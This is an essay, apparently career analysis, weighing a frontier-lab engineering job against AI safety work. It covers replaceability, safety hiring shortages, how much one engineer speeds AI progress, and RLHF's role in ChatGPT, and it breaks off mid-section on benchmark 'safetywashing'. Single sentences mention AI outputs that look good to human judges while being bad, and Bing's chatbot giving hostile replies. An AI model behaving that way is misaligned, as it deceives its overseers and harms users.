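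The labs' spending also suggests that one more engineer adds less than one worker to the industry. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on staff and $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure. Raising everyone's pay by 10% would have increased that total by only 2.6%. An employer with costs like these has little reason to hire fewer people when pay rises or more when it falls, so its demand for engineers is probably inelastic. If so, because the supply of programmers is elastic, each additional engineer probably adds less than half a worker.

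That estimate doesn't apply while a lab practises threshold hiring, as Kuhn says Jane Street does. Outsiders can't easily tell whether labs hire this way. OpenAI's target of 8,000 looks like a budget for a set number of posts. But Contrary Research, an investor's research service, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke in November 2024 of slowing hiring to protect quality. A company with a fixed standard would do that when good applicants ran short. Anthropic then grew more than fivefold in under two years. Either it found far more people who met the old standard, or it lowered the standard, as Christiano would have predicted.

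The market for famous researchers is different. Kabir mentions one who left Meta a year after being recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. No company would knowingly pay that much for someone it could easily replace, although it might pay partly to keep the person away from a rival. Hiring from another lab doesn't change the number of people working at the frontier, but hiring from a bank or a games studio increases it, at least until other people adjust.

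An ordinary engineer who declines an offer can therefore expect the lab to fill the post within months. But several labs are expanding and recruiting the same kinds of people, so the runner-up at one may well get a job at another. In that case, how much the engineer would add to the labs' combined staff matters more than *p* at one lab.

### What safety employers said they lacked

Safety groups hire engineers too, and the premise that safety research posts are harder to fill doesn't account for this. In 2021 Andy Jones of Anthropic wrote that a shortage of great engineers, rather than of researchers, was holding back the company's safety work, though it wanted more of both. He said several other safety organisations had told him the same.

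Jones traced the shortage to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released the year before. Until then, safety researchers could mostly just predict what might go wrong with powerful systems. GPT-3 was weak by later standards but capable enough for researchers to look for some of the same problems by experiment. The experiments needed custom software, sometimes millions of lines of it, and few people in the field had learned to build software on that scale. Jones encouraged people to apply if they could write a substantial addition to a major machine-learning library, or learn to in a month or two. Every engineer then at Anthropic had been a very good software engineer before moving into safety.

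This creates a problem for the case against the lab's offer. If safety groups are short of the same engineers that labs hire, the first premise, that these engineers are plentiful, conflicts with the fourth, that they are scarce. Both can be true only if safety employers need more than engineering skill or cannot compete for people who have it. Jones did also ask that applicants have thought carefully about the future of AI, which narrows the field, though probably less than requiring years of research experience would.

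Jones was also recruiting, which gives employers a reason to emphasise shortages. There was plenty of interest at the time. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, received about 500 applications for a machine-learning course with 20 places. It made room for 30 people and still turned away many who seemed very promising.

Broader evidence came in the winter and spring of 2024, when MATS Research held 31 interviews with senior people in the field. Kidd describes the results in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast episode from early 2026. MATS sorted technical safety workers into three types:

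- **Connectors** turn theoretical arguments about AI risk into new lines of research, and often found organisations to pursue them.
- **Iterators** design and run experiments within an existing line of research. They include both scientists and engineers.
- **Amplifiers** manage people and projects, and know enough about research to do it well.

Most of the demand was for iterators. The labs' safety teams had long backlogs of experiments and wanted experienced people who could work through them quickly. Small nonprofits wanted iterators too, while organisations of ten to thirty people were more likely to want amplifiers. Hardly anyone wanted connectors, because a typical small organisation already had one in its founder and needed people to test the founder's ideas.

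These results support Jones in part. The type of person most in demand could run experiments, which takes a lot of engineering but also some scientific judgment. Someone from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, thought MATS had underrated research engineers, without whom one of the team's best-known papers would have been impossible. The same person said the team most needed managers.

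A serious limitation of the study is that organisations can describe the staff they need for their current plans, but the field may need people who would start something different. One reader compared the study to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The interviews were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check whether a few large employers account for most of the demand. According to Kidd, MATS looked for organisations that were hiring, which probably made the shortage of people look worse than it was.

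The emphasis had shifted by the autumn and winter of 2025, when MATS Research heard in 23 interviews that the field had many talented junior people but too few senior ones to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the work falls, so even organisations with money to spare couldn't safely grow much faster. They hired people who could work alone from the start, and trusted recommendations from colleagues they knew more than publications or job interviews.

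When employers hire through recommendations, replaceability depends on whether they can recognise a capable substitute, as well as whether one exists. If they cannot, the post stays empty or goes to someone weaker with better contacts. So *p* can be low even in a field with many able applicants, and someone a respected researcher will vouch for may be harder to replace than their ability alone would suggest.

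Posts for building safeguards into live products are hard to fill from outside the lab, because they require senior software skills and knowledge of the company's systems. The pool of candidates inside the lab is much larger. If a capabilities engineer moves into such a post, the lab can hire a replacement from the general market. The transfer may be good for safety, but it probably doesn't leave the capabilities team smaller for long.

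The 2025 study is also weaker evidence than its influence might suggest. One person conducted all the interviews, analysed them and wrote the report, which MATS describes as a synthesis of impressions and not a quantitative study. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. It also runs a mentoring programme, so it has an interest in finding that mentoring is the bottleneck. A reader who asked how well the 2024 results had held up was told that MATS had not formally checked. Still, the shortage of supervisors fits Kidd's account that managers at OpenAI may have ten to twenty people reporting to them and that one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had eighteen.

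### Fellowships and the people they turn away

Many juniors try to enter the field through a fellowship, a few months of supervised research with a stipend. Kidd says that MATS accepted 4% to 5% of the people who filled in its first form for a recent round, and around 7% of those who then applied to particular mentors. As he remembers it, the acceptance rate for Anthropic's fellowship was about 2%.

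Low acceptance rates make it look harder to get a fellowship than it is, because people apply to several programmes. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same ten programmes, every programme takes 50 of them, and nobody gets two places. Each programme accepts 5% of its applicants, but half of the 1,000 people get a place. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train people for AI safety, counted more than 20 research fellowship programmes in 2026 and expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year.

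Fellows outnumber the jobs available to them afterwards. Kairos and Constellation put the number of safety researchers at a few thousand, and Kidd cites an estimate that the field grows by about 25% a year. If a few thousand means 3,000, that growth adds 750 jobs a year, or about one for every three fellows. The comparison is rough, because departures also open up posts, and some fellows go back to university or do a second fellowship. The gap is probably widening, since applications to MATS have been growing by 40% to 70% a year. If applications for safety jobs in general grow by 50% a year and jobs by 25%, applications per job rise by a fifth every year.

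Of 446 past MATS fellows, 80% have gone on to permanent work in AI safety, much more than one in three. That count includes independent researchers who live on grants. But MATS chooses people who are already close to ready for such work, and some of them would have found it without the programme. The figure shows that employers value the people MATS selects, but it is weaker evidence of what the programme adds or of the prospects of those it rejects.

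Someone who accepts a fellowship is highly replaceable, because the number of places is fixed, as at a British medical school, and plenty of capable people want them. Accepting can still be a good decision if the person would use the training better than the runner-up.

Kairos and Constellation argue that the field lacks generalists more than researchers. By generalists they mean programme managers, recruiters, grantmakers, founders and organisation leaders. In their experience, an advertisement for a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while one for a generalist post may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five meet the core requirements. They expected about 300 fellows in generalist work in 2026, compared with 2,000 or more in research. They also think additional researchers are becoming less useful, especially those outside the top tenth.

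They based this on two years of running talent programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. They also used the post to announce a residency for generalists, so they had something to promote. Part of the shortage comes from requiring generalists to share the mission and already understand the field. The post exempts jobs such as finance and law, where an experienced professional usually needs no background in AI safety. If employers relaxed those requirements for programme managers, the shortage would shrink, though the people they hired might make worse decisions.

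Research posts attract dozens of qualified applicants, yet Kidd reports that hiring managers have the money and say that "people are not at our bar." Both can be true if "qualified" means different things. A recent fellow with a good paper might meet every requirement in an advertisement and still need an hour a day from someone who has no time to spare. Kairos and Constellation would count that person as qualified, but a manager with eighteen reports might not hire them.

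### Three meanings of "hard to fill"

An employer might call a post hard to fill because few people apply, few applicants are good enough, or there isn't enough money or supervision to hire more of the good ones. These reasons have very different consequences for someone with an offer.

| Why hiring is hard | What happens if the applicant declines | Effect of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Few people apply | The post probably stays empty | Close to the full value of the work |
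| Many apply, few are good enough | The post stays empty or goes to someone clearly weaker | Large |
| Many are good enough, but money or supervision limits the number of posts | Another capable person gets the post | Small, plus whatever that person does elsewhere |

If safety posts are harder to fill, that strengthens the case for a safety career only in the first two situations. In the third, both the organisation and applicants find the hiring process difficult, but one more good applicant changes little.

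An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a junior researcher does 5 units of good a year with supervision and 1 unit without it. There is money for more staff, and plenty of equally good juniors want a supervised post. If one more junior applies and gets the next post, someone just as good misses out and does 1 unit alone. By the formula for a single post, the newcomer adds 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 unit a year.

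Now suppose a senior researcher joins who does 10 units of good and can also supervise five juniors, and that nobody else could have taken the senior post. The five juniors each go from 1 unit to 5, which adds 20, so the senior researcher adds 30 in all. The ratio of thirty to one depends on the invented numbers, but the reason for the gap, that a senior researcher creates posts while a junior takes one, does not. If money ran out as well, the senior researcher would have nobody to supervise and would add only 10.

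Juniors can later become supervisors, but an additional junior helps end the shortage of supervisors only by increasing the number of people in training. As long as supervision limits the number of training places, someone else would have taken the same place and become a supervisor a few years later. A newcomer who trains without taking one of these places, for example by managing engineers in another industry, does increase the supply.

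Kidd says that people on the labs' safety teams earn the same as their colleagues, which suggests that labs recruit for both kinds of work from one pool of talent. He puts pay for junior software engineers at around $350,000. He would bet that mid-level and senior staff make over a million dollars, but has no private data. Outside the labs, pay varies widely. According to Kidd, the nonprofit METR, which measures what AI systems can do, offers more than $300,000 for most roles. He said research scientists at FAR.AI, another safety nonprofit, earned something like $100,000 to $170,000, but thought that figure might be out of date.

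Low pay can keep a post open even when plenty of people could do the job. An engineer willing to work for a third of a lab salary is then hard to replace because few other capable people would accept the pay. The engineer in London might be in this position, because other people with lab offers have an obvious reason to turn the AI Security Institute down. The applicant would have to ask the institute whether enough other good engineers accept its offers.

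If an employer would hire a second person as good as the applicant, it is short of good enough candidates, and accepting its offer probably adds a worker. If it would not, the number of posts is the limit, and somebody else is likely to fill this one if the applicant declines. MATS heard of both cases from employers, as some small groups could not find good enough people, while some larger organisations had the capacity to grow but could not get their own bureaucracies to approve more posts.

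If the lab would also hire both people, turning down its offer leaves it with one fewer engineer, so scarcity counts against taking the lab job as well as for taking the safety post.

### AI agents and the demand for people

All these estimates depend on how much work still needs a person. In MATS's late 2025 interviews, some teams at frontier labs said their way of working had completely changed in three years, and they were moving towards agents that build whole features by themselves. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than junior ones, because they noticed when an agent's code was badly designed and told the agent what to fix. Juniors often accepted poor code that somebody later had to rewrite.

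The organisations therefore expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people who can choose promising research questions, judge results and direct many agents at once. The change may come sooner than they forecast, because agents at Anthropic already work many hours for each hour an employee works.

Agents have not reduced the labs' demand for people so far. Anthropic's headcount kept growing while its engineers' code contributions multiplied. If each engineer becomes more productive and the company has more work than it can finish, another engineer can be worth more. Revenue per employee at Anthropic rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, according to EconoTimes. Most of that growth came from better models and more customers, so the figure doesn't measure what one more engineer would add, but it helps explain why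 the company can keep hiring at such high pay.

AI agents probably make people who do routine work easier to replace. If an engineer leaves a team whose members each direct several agents, the others can start a few more and cover some of the missing work the same day. An empty post then disrupts the team less than it used to, even if it takes just as long to fill. This applies equally to capabilities engineers who maintain dashboards and safety engineers who write test harnesses.

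The effect may be the opposite for work that depends on judgment. Suppose an engineer's good decisions lead to 10 units of useful work a year and the runner-up's lead to 9. If agents let each of them direct six times as much work with the same quality of judgment, they would produce 60 and 54 units. The runner-up is still 90% as good, but the gap has grown from 1 unit to 6. A small advantage therefore matters more, including when the engineer is building something harmful. The gap grows much less if checking the agents' work takes up all the extra time.

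People in the field disagree about which skills will be scarce next. Most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as agents take over running experiments. Kidd expects amplifiers to be the most wanted, because agents lower the technical skill people need and leave management as the bottleneck. Kairos and Constellation prefer generalists because they think safety research may be automated sooner than most other work. When MATS asked people to predict future needs in 2024, they gave conflicting answers, so none of these forecasts deserves much weight on its own.

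They agree more about the present. A junior who mainly offers fast coding is competing with other juniors and increasingly with agents. Kidd thinks young people have one advantage, since many have used the new tools daily from the start, and some companies now let candidates use AI in coding interviews. Agents may also worsen the shortage of supervisors. A senior researcher can spend a spare hour teaching a junior or directing agents, and the agents will often produce more that week. If enough senior people choose the agents, fewer juniors will get the experience they need to supervise others later.

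An experienced software engineer, such as the one in London, is harder to replace in both jobs than a new graduate, because the lab and the institute both now want the people who direct agents to have years of experience spotting bad designs. The engineer's choice between the two jobs therefore matters more.

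## How much one more engineer speeds up AI

If the engineer in London joined the lab, the industry would have a little more labour and powerful AI would arrive a little sooner. An anonymous expert quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* argues that the difference is tiny. About 6,000 authors attended the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so one more person adds 1/6,000 to the field. The expert thinks the same person could easily do more good than that by bringing ideas from other fields into safety research or by influencing how a lab behaves.

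One six-thousandth of three years is about 4.4 hours. Taking the job would speed up AI by that much if it added exactly one average worker to the field and if progress rose in proportion to the number of workers, but neither condition is likely to hold.

### From a share to hours

With *n* again for the net addition, let *q* be the newcomer's productivity relative to the average worker, and *N* the number of comparable workers. The newcomer then raises the field's total labour by *nq*/*N*. Let λ be the percentage by which progress speeds up when labour grows by 1%. A milestone that is *T* days away arrives sooner by about the same fraction as progress speeds up:

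days brought forward ≈ (*n* × *q* × λ ÷ *N*) × *T*.

Suppose there are 5,000 comparable workers, the net addition is a half, the engineer is average, λ is 0.5 and the milestone is three years away. The fraction is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 5,000 = 0.00005, so the engineer brings the milestone forward by 0.00005 of 1,095 days, or about 1.3 hours. This assumes the engineer works for all three years. Someone who left after one year would bring it forward by 26 minutes.

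The 5,000 is a round number. Anthropic has 5,300 employees and OpenAI planned to have 8,000 by the end of 2026, for a total of 13,300. Many of them work in sales, finance or support, so a second estimate might count only half. Including engineers at Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese labs would raise that estimate.

| Comparable workers | Average engineer | Engineer ten times as productive |
|---|---|---|
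| 5,000 | 1.3 hours | 13 hours |
| 6,650 (half the staff of the two companies) | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| 13,300 (all their staff) | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

The field could be defined much more widely. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted about 1.6 million American job postings for AI development work between January 2010 and February 2026. If half a million people did such work, the average one would bring the milestone forward by 47 seconds. But most of them would be adapting existing models for ordinary businesses, and would contribute far less to the frontier than an engineer who trains frontier models. A wider definition therefore needs a higher *q*, which partly offsets the larger headcount. The NeurIPS figure has the same problem, because many of those 6,000 authors were academics whose papers had little to do with training large models.

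The field is also growing. If the number of workers started at 5,000 and doubled every year, the engineer's average share over the three years would be about two fifths of the starting share, and the 1.3 hours would shrink to 33 minutes.

### Unequal engineers

Another expert 80,000 Hours quotes thinks averages are misleading here, because the best researchers and engineers "single handedly contribute to large amounts of total progress". If so, most engineers must be below average. Suppose 250 of the 5,000 do half of the work. Each of them is then ten times as productive as the average, while each of the other 4,750 is about half as productive as the average. An ordinary engineer would bring the milestone forward by 41 minutes, and one of the top 250 by 13 hours.

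Even 13 hours is too low for the top engineer. Multiplying the net addition by *q* means assuming that a brilliant newcomer pushes out someone equally brilliant half the time, but the person pushed out is more likely to be ordinary. If so, the labs gain 10 − 0.5 × 0.53, or about 9.7 average engineers' worth of work, and the milestone comes about 26 hours sooner. Replaceability therefore halves the effect of an ordinary engineer but hardly reduces that of an exceptional one.

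An engineer also has a small chance of speeding up AI a great deal. A third expert, who generally favours taking capabilities jobs that improve relations between labs, makes an exception for a stroke of genius that would bring human-level AI forward by six months. A one in 3,300 chance of having such an idea would, on average, speed up AI by another 1.3 hours. Few applicants could tell whether their own chance is higher or lower than that.

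The type of work matters too. A fourth expert worries most about work that removes bottlenecks to human-level AI, especially by making large models more efficient to train. Such work has less effect if it only suits today's hardware or if several other teams are doing similar work. 80,000 Hours thinks building larger models speeds up AI most. It thinks fine-tuning and building applications matter less, although good products attract investment that pays for the next model. An engineer on the pretraining team probably has a higher *q* than an equally able colleague who builds a customer dashboard.

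### Machines as well as people

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so doubling the number of researchers doesn't double progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45.

For software progress, the exponent on labour is λ. With the same machines, 10% more labour makes progress about 5% faster, and twice the labour makes it 46% faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also treats labour and machines as about equally important. Both numbers are modelling assumptions, but they are why 0.5 is a reasonable starting value for λ.

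For AI progress as a whole, λ should be lower. Models improve through better methods and through training on more chips, and one more engineer mainly affects the methods. Cotra estimates that methods would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. This implies that methods account for half to two thirds of normal progress, so λ is about 0.25 to 0.33, which reduces the 1.3 hours to between 40 and 53 minutes.

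Labs' spending provides a rough check. With a formula of this kind, a company that spends efficiently divides its money between inputs in proportion to their exponents. In the first half of 2026, staff received 26% of what Anthropic spent on people and computing. Some of the computing served customers. If half of it did, excluding that half would raise the share for staff to 41%, although some of the staff served customers too. Neither figure is far from the estimates above.

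The formula also assumes that people can always partly make up for a shortage of machines. If a lab's machines were fully booked, another engineer with ideas to test would mostly wait in a queue, and λ would be close to zero. But the shortage would increase the effect of an engineer who makes training more efficient, because the savings would leave room for other people's experiments. Pretraining engineers mostly do this second kind of work.

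### When agents do much of the work

AI agents now do part of the work and appear to have sped up research a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

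Scores on the main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

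The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Tadepalli disputes the 80%. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, separate from the computing power used to train the final model. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half after allowing for those extra machines. The argument is plausible, and it matters for λ because the speed-up is weaker evidence of what extra labour can do if much of it came from machines for experiments.

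Cotra works out how much labour the doubling would have required. Methods would have to improve two to three times as fast, allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it. Because labour is only half of what goes into better methods, that range has to be squared to get the labour required, which is four to nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure may be around ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelve times.

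Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. Ten engineers lose time to meetings, some duplicated work and waiting for each other's results, which one engineer working ten times as fast would avoid. Extra staff therefore probably speed up research less than an exponent of 0.5 implies, and the estimate for one engineer should come down again.

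Agents also affect the estimate in a way that depends on how much they need people. If they multiply everyone's output equally, the engineer's share of the work stays the same, but the milestone is closer. At double speed, three years of progress take 18 months, and the engineer's effect falls from 1.3 hours to 39 minutes. If agents work just as well without the engineer, they count as extra workers. Agents at Anthropic work six hours for every hour an employee works. If each of those hours were worth as much as a person's, the engineer's share would fall to a seventh of what it was, and the effect to 11 minutes.

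For now the first case is closer to the truth, because agents still spend most of each session waiting for a person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a model that matches or beats skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing goals. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers at the company saw signs that this might change soon. Until then, an engineer who is unusually good at choosing goals may have a high *q*.

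If one engineer gets a lab to a certain point an hour early, and later progress depends only on what the lab has already achieved, the lab reaches every later stage an hour early too. Better AI helps to build still better AI, so the gain in capability may grow, but the time saved stays at one hour. The time saved shrinks if the lab has to wait for something with its own timetable, such as a delivery of chips.

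### The safety field's smaller workforce

All of these estimates are small, but that doesn't mean one person's choice of job is unimportant. A safety researcher also does only a small share of a field's work, so an engineer who ignores the harm of a lab job because their share is small would have to ignore the benefit of a safety job too.

The safety field is much smaller, though. In September 2025, about 70 organisations employed roughly 600 people full-time on technical AI safety, and about 45 others employed about 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The technical workforce had been growing by 21% a year. These figures come mostly from public information about organisations known for safety work, so they leave out many academics. They also undercount some organisations. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, for example, is listed with 10 people but had about 18 working on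 technical safety. Kairos and Constellation put the number of safety researchers in 2026 at a few thousand. A year's growth can't explain the difference, so the two counts must cover different groups of people.

With the same net addition, productivity and λ as in the first example, one more safety researcher would move technical safety forward over three years by about 11 hours if the field has 600 people, and by 2.2 hours if it has 3,000. The lab engineer moves AI forward by 1.3 hours. The safety researcher therefore moves their field forward between 1.7 and 8 times as far, or up to 22 times as far if the comparison uses all the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

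If the safety field loses an hour of work for each hour sooner that powerful AI arrives, the engineer takes away 1.3 hours of safety progress. The researcher adds 11 hours if the field has 600 people, and 2.2 if it has 3,000. The expert who stressed unequal talent claimed that a gifted person who chooses safety over capabilities has twice the impact, by slowing one field and speeding up the other. With these numbers, avoiding the lab job adds only 12% to the benefit of the safety job in the smaller field and 60% in the larger one, so the good done in the safety job matters more than the harm avoided at the lab.

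This comparison probably understates the harm from losing time. Governments also use that time to write laws, and companies use it to improve security. Some research also can't go faster with more people. One expert quoted by 80,000 Hours describes a problem that would take 20 years to solve without human-level AI to study and 10 years with it. If the world has only five years after such AI arrives, researchers have to start well before it does, and hiring more of them later won't make up for the delay. But the safety researcher's share is worth less if the work leads nowhere, or if the results also speed up AI.

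Suppose an extra year of preparation would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point. This number is invented, and many people would choose a higher or lower one. Losing 1.3 hours of preparation would then raise the chance by about 1.5 in a million, which is 12,000 expected deaths with eight billion people alive. This estimate leaves out any benefit of having powerful AI 1.3 hours earlier. Still, someone who believes the risk is anywhere near this size can't dismiss the effect as too small to matter.

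The calculation also explains why the NeurIPS expert exempted large labs and funders from the small-share argument. If a funder's decision put 1,000 more average engineers on the market, the milestone in the first example would arrive about seven weeks sooner. Career advice read by thousands of people has some of the same effect.

### Whether speeding up AI is harmful

So far this section has counted each hour that AI arrives sooner as an hour lost. 80,000 Hours calls this simple argument very powerful, because an earlier arrival leaves less time to reduce the risks. Several of the experts it consulted agree, and one thinks the harm outweighs any influence a worried employee could have on colleagues. Another thinks the considerations on both sides are of similar size. In that expert's view, faster progress leaves less time for research, regulation and cautious people to reach senior posts,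 but it may also mean that fewer companies are close to building powerful AI when the most dangerous period comes.

The main argument on the other side is that faster progress now could make a sudden jump less likely later. Factories keep making chips whether or not anyone discovers better methods. If the decisive methods come late, companies can immediately run them on an enormous stock of accumulated machines, called a hardware overhang, and AI might go from useful to dangerous in months. The build-up is slower if the methods come while there are fewer chips, which gives researchers more time with systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are still safe to study. A similar overhang can form in money if companies hold back spending now and then increase it suddenly.

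A sudden increase is still possible. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half. These companies could therefore expand their computing capacity faster than chip production grows for a few years, by taking over capacity that others now use. Once they hold most of it, their growth will depend more on chip production, and a delay will build up a smaller surplus relative to the capacity they already have.

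The overhang justifies speeding up AI only if the time gained later is worth more than the time lost now. Suppose that an hour of safety research with nearly dangerous systems is worth five hours today. Bringing AI forward by an hour then helps only if it lengthens the later period by more than 12 minutes. Nobody has measured how much more the later research is worth or how much longer the later period would be, and people disagree about both.

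The argument was stronger when the dangerous period seemed far off. The NeurIPS expert, for instance, assumed that losing time early matters little compared with being better prepared near the end. If AI has already doubled the speed of research at one leading lab, an hour lost now may be an hour lost from that later period, when the models are most worth studying. METR's assessment is therefore a reason to put less weight on the overhang, even for someone who found the argument convincing a few years ago.

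Others defend speeding up AI by arguing that it matters who builds powerful AI first. 80,000 Hours accepts that an unusually responsible company could reduce the risk by staying ahead of careless ones. Anthropic similarly argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. One of the anonymous experts calls it "extremely irresponsible" to use such arguments as an excuse for speeding up.

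A lead only makes the world safer if the company uses the extra time to be more careful. With the first example's numbers and a workforce of 5,300, an engineer who joins Anthropic moves the company forward by about 1.2 hours over three years. If rivals can't copy the work, the company could spend those 1.2 hours testing a model before release. If the company releases the model as soon as it is ready, the lead adds no caution, and competitors may hurry to catch up. If competitors copy the method within weeks, everyone moves faster and the lead disappears.

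Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* mentions that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for labs to coordinate on the pace of frontier AI development. That is compatible with wanting to stay ahead, since the company in front can slow down a little without losing its place. But it also suggests that the head of a leading lab doesn't regard faster progress as good in itself. The engineer would have to judge whether the company would give up some of its lead, taking competitors' behaviour into account.

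An engineer who is unsure whether speeding up AI is harmful can discount the harm. If they think there is a 70% chance that getting AI an hour sooner would be harmful and a 30% chance that it would be equally beneficial, the expected harm is 40% of the full amount, so a speedup of 1.3 hours is as bad as about half an hour of certain harm. If the harm would be five times as large as the benefit, the chance of benefit offsets less than a tenth of the expected harm.

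## How safety work and engineering skill feed capabilities

Safety work can also speed up the development of powerful AI in two ways. A lab can use a safety team's results to make its models better or easier to sell, and it can hire people who learned their skills on safety projects. The first matters more for research and the second for engineering.

### From a safety project to ChatGPT

A language model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, because both happen in the text it learned from. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such a model into an assistant in three steps. First, people write good answers, and the model trains on them. Next, the model produces several answers to the same request, people mark the better ones, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict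 their choices. Finally, the first model answers new requests, and training makes the answers that the reward model scores highly more likely.

The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and engineers usually train it on the assumption that

chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r_A* − *r_B*)).

A lead of one point means people would choose A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. The comparisons people have already made can then be used to estimate what they would think of millions of new answers.

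Paul Christiano, who led much of the early RLHF work at OpenAI, was motivated by a safety problem. Christiano (2023) explains in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that in the simplest plans for controlling advanced AI, people judge what a system does and train it towards behaviour they approve of. Human judgments are expensive, and before 2017 most researchers he spoke to thought the approach impractical. He wanted to show that it worked so that researchers could move on to its deeper failures, such as bad actions that look good to the judge.

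The first project, in 2017, went surprisingly well. A larger team then spent 2018 and 2019 applying the method to language models, which required a lot of new training infrastructure. A follow-up paper brought the method close to production quality. Some of the team began using it in OpenAI's products and became a separate team.

That team's InstructGPT showed the method's commercial value. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* recommends the work even to people who care only about capabilities, because a model with 1.3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) performed as well as one with 175 billion. ChatGPT followed in late 2022 and attracted users, investors and competitors.

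RLHF probably sped up AI mainly through this attention and money. An anonymous expert consulted by 80,000 Hours points out that such training makes a language model more useful without giving the underlying model a much better understanding of the world.

### How much RLHF sped things up

Christiano thinks the effect was small. In January 2023 he argued that RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, because training on good example answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. But even three days is about 55 times the 1.3 hours estimated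 earlier for an average lab engineer.

Oliver Habryka, commenting on the post, objected that ChatGPT had just become a huge success and differed from GPT-3 mainly in its use of RLHF. He thought ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano found this unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was comparing it with $200 billion to $500 billion of AI investment in a year, and he could accept that ChatGPT had added the equivalent of 2% to 5%. He estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI 1 to 4 weeks closer. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected much of the new money to fund work aimed directly at human-level AI, and because Google and Microsoft had begun to race.

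Their estimates differ by a factor of four to eight, and both cover the whole ChatGPT launch. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. Christiano gave more weight to the free chat interface and to the fact that the public didn't know how good language models had already become.

The best available comparison is between two 2022 OpenAI models, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the other trained by RLHF, with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the second was modestly better, but these are inconclusive because OpenAI may also have changed other things. Average quality may also be the wrong measure. One participant in the discussion suggested that RLHF does more to prevent bad answers than to produce good ones, and a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries most about the bad ones. Habryka thought this view was supported by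 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which apparently was not trained with RLHF and became notorious for hostile replies. Others thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

The two sides also disagreed about replaceability. Habryka noted that Anthropic was the only other capabilities lab to have built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, and many of the same people worked there. Christiano argued that RLHF was bound to come, and that developing it early let safety researchers start sooner on harder problems. If so, both the benefit and the harm come from having RLHF a year or two early. One participant conceded that most of the follow-up methods hadn't worked well on models the size of GPT-3, and that he had misjudged the necessary size by a factor of about a hundred. Safety researchers might therefore have lost little by waiting for somebody else to develop RLHF. This criticism is more serious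 than the dispute over weeks because it reduces the benefit, however large or small the harm was.

Ryan Kidd of MATS told The Cognitive Revolution that he is evenly split on whether RLHF sped up capabilities unnecessarily. He thinks someone else would have developed it before long. He also doubts that delaying ChatGPT by a year or two would have produced much more safety research, because the field was tiny then and grew partly because of the attention ChatGPT brought.

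### Whether safety scores simply track capability

Researchers have also looked for a more general pattern beyond RLHF. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, measure safety separately from general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, put all the tests on the same scale, and calculated the weighted sum of scores that varied most between models. They used this sum, which captured about 71% of the variation in scores, as each model's capabilities score.

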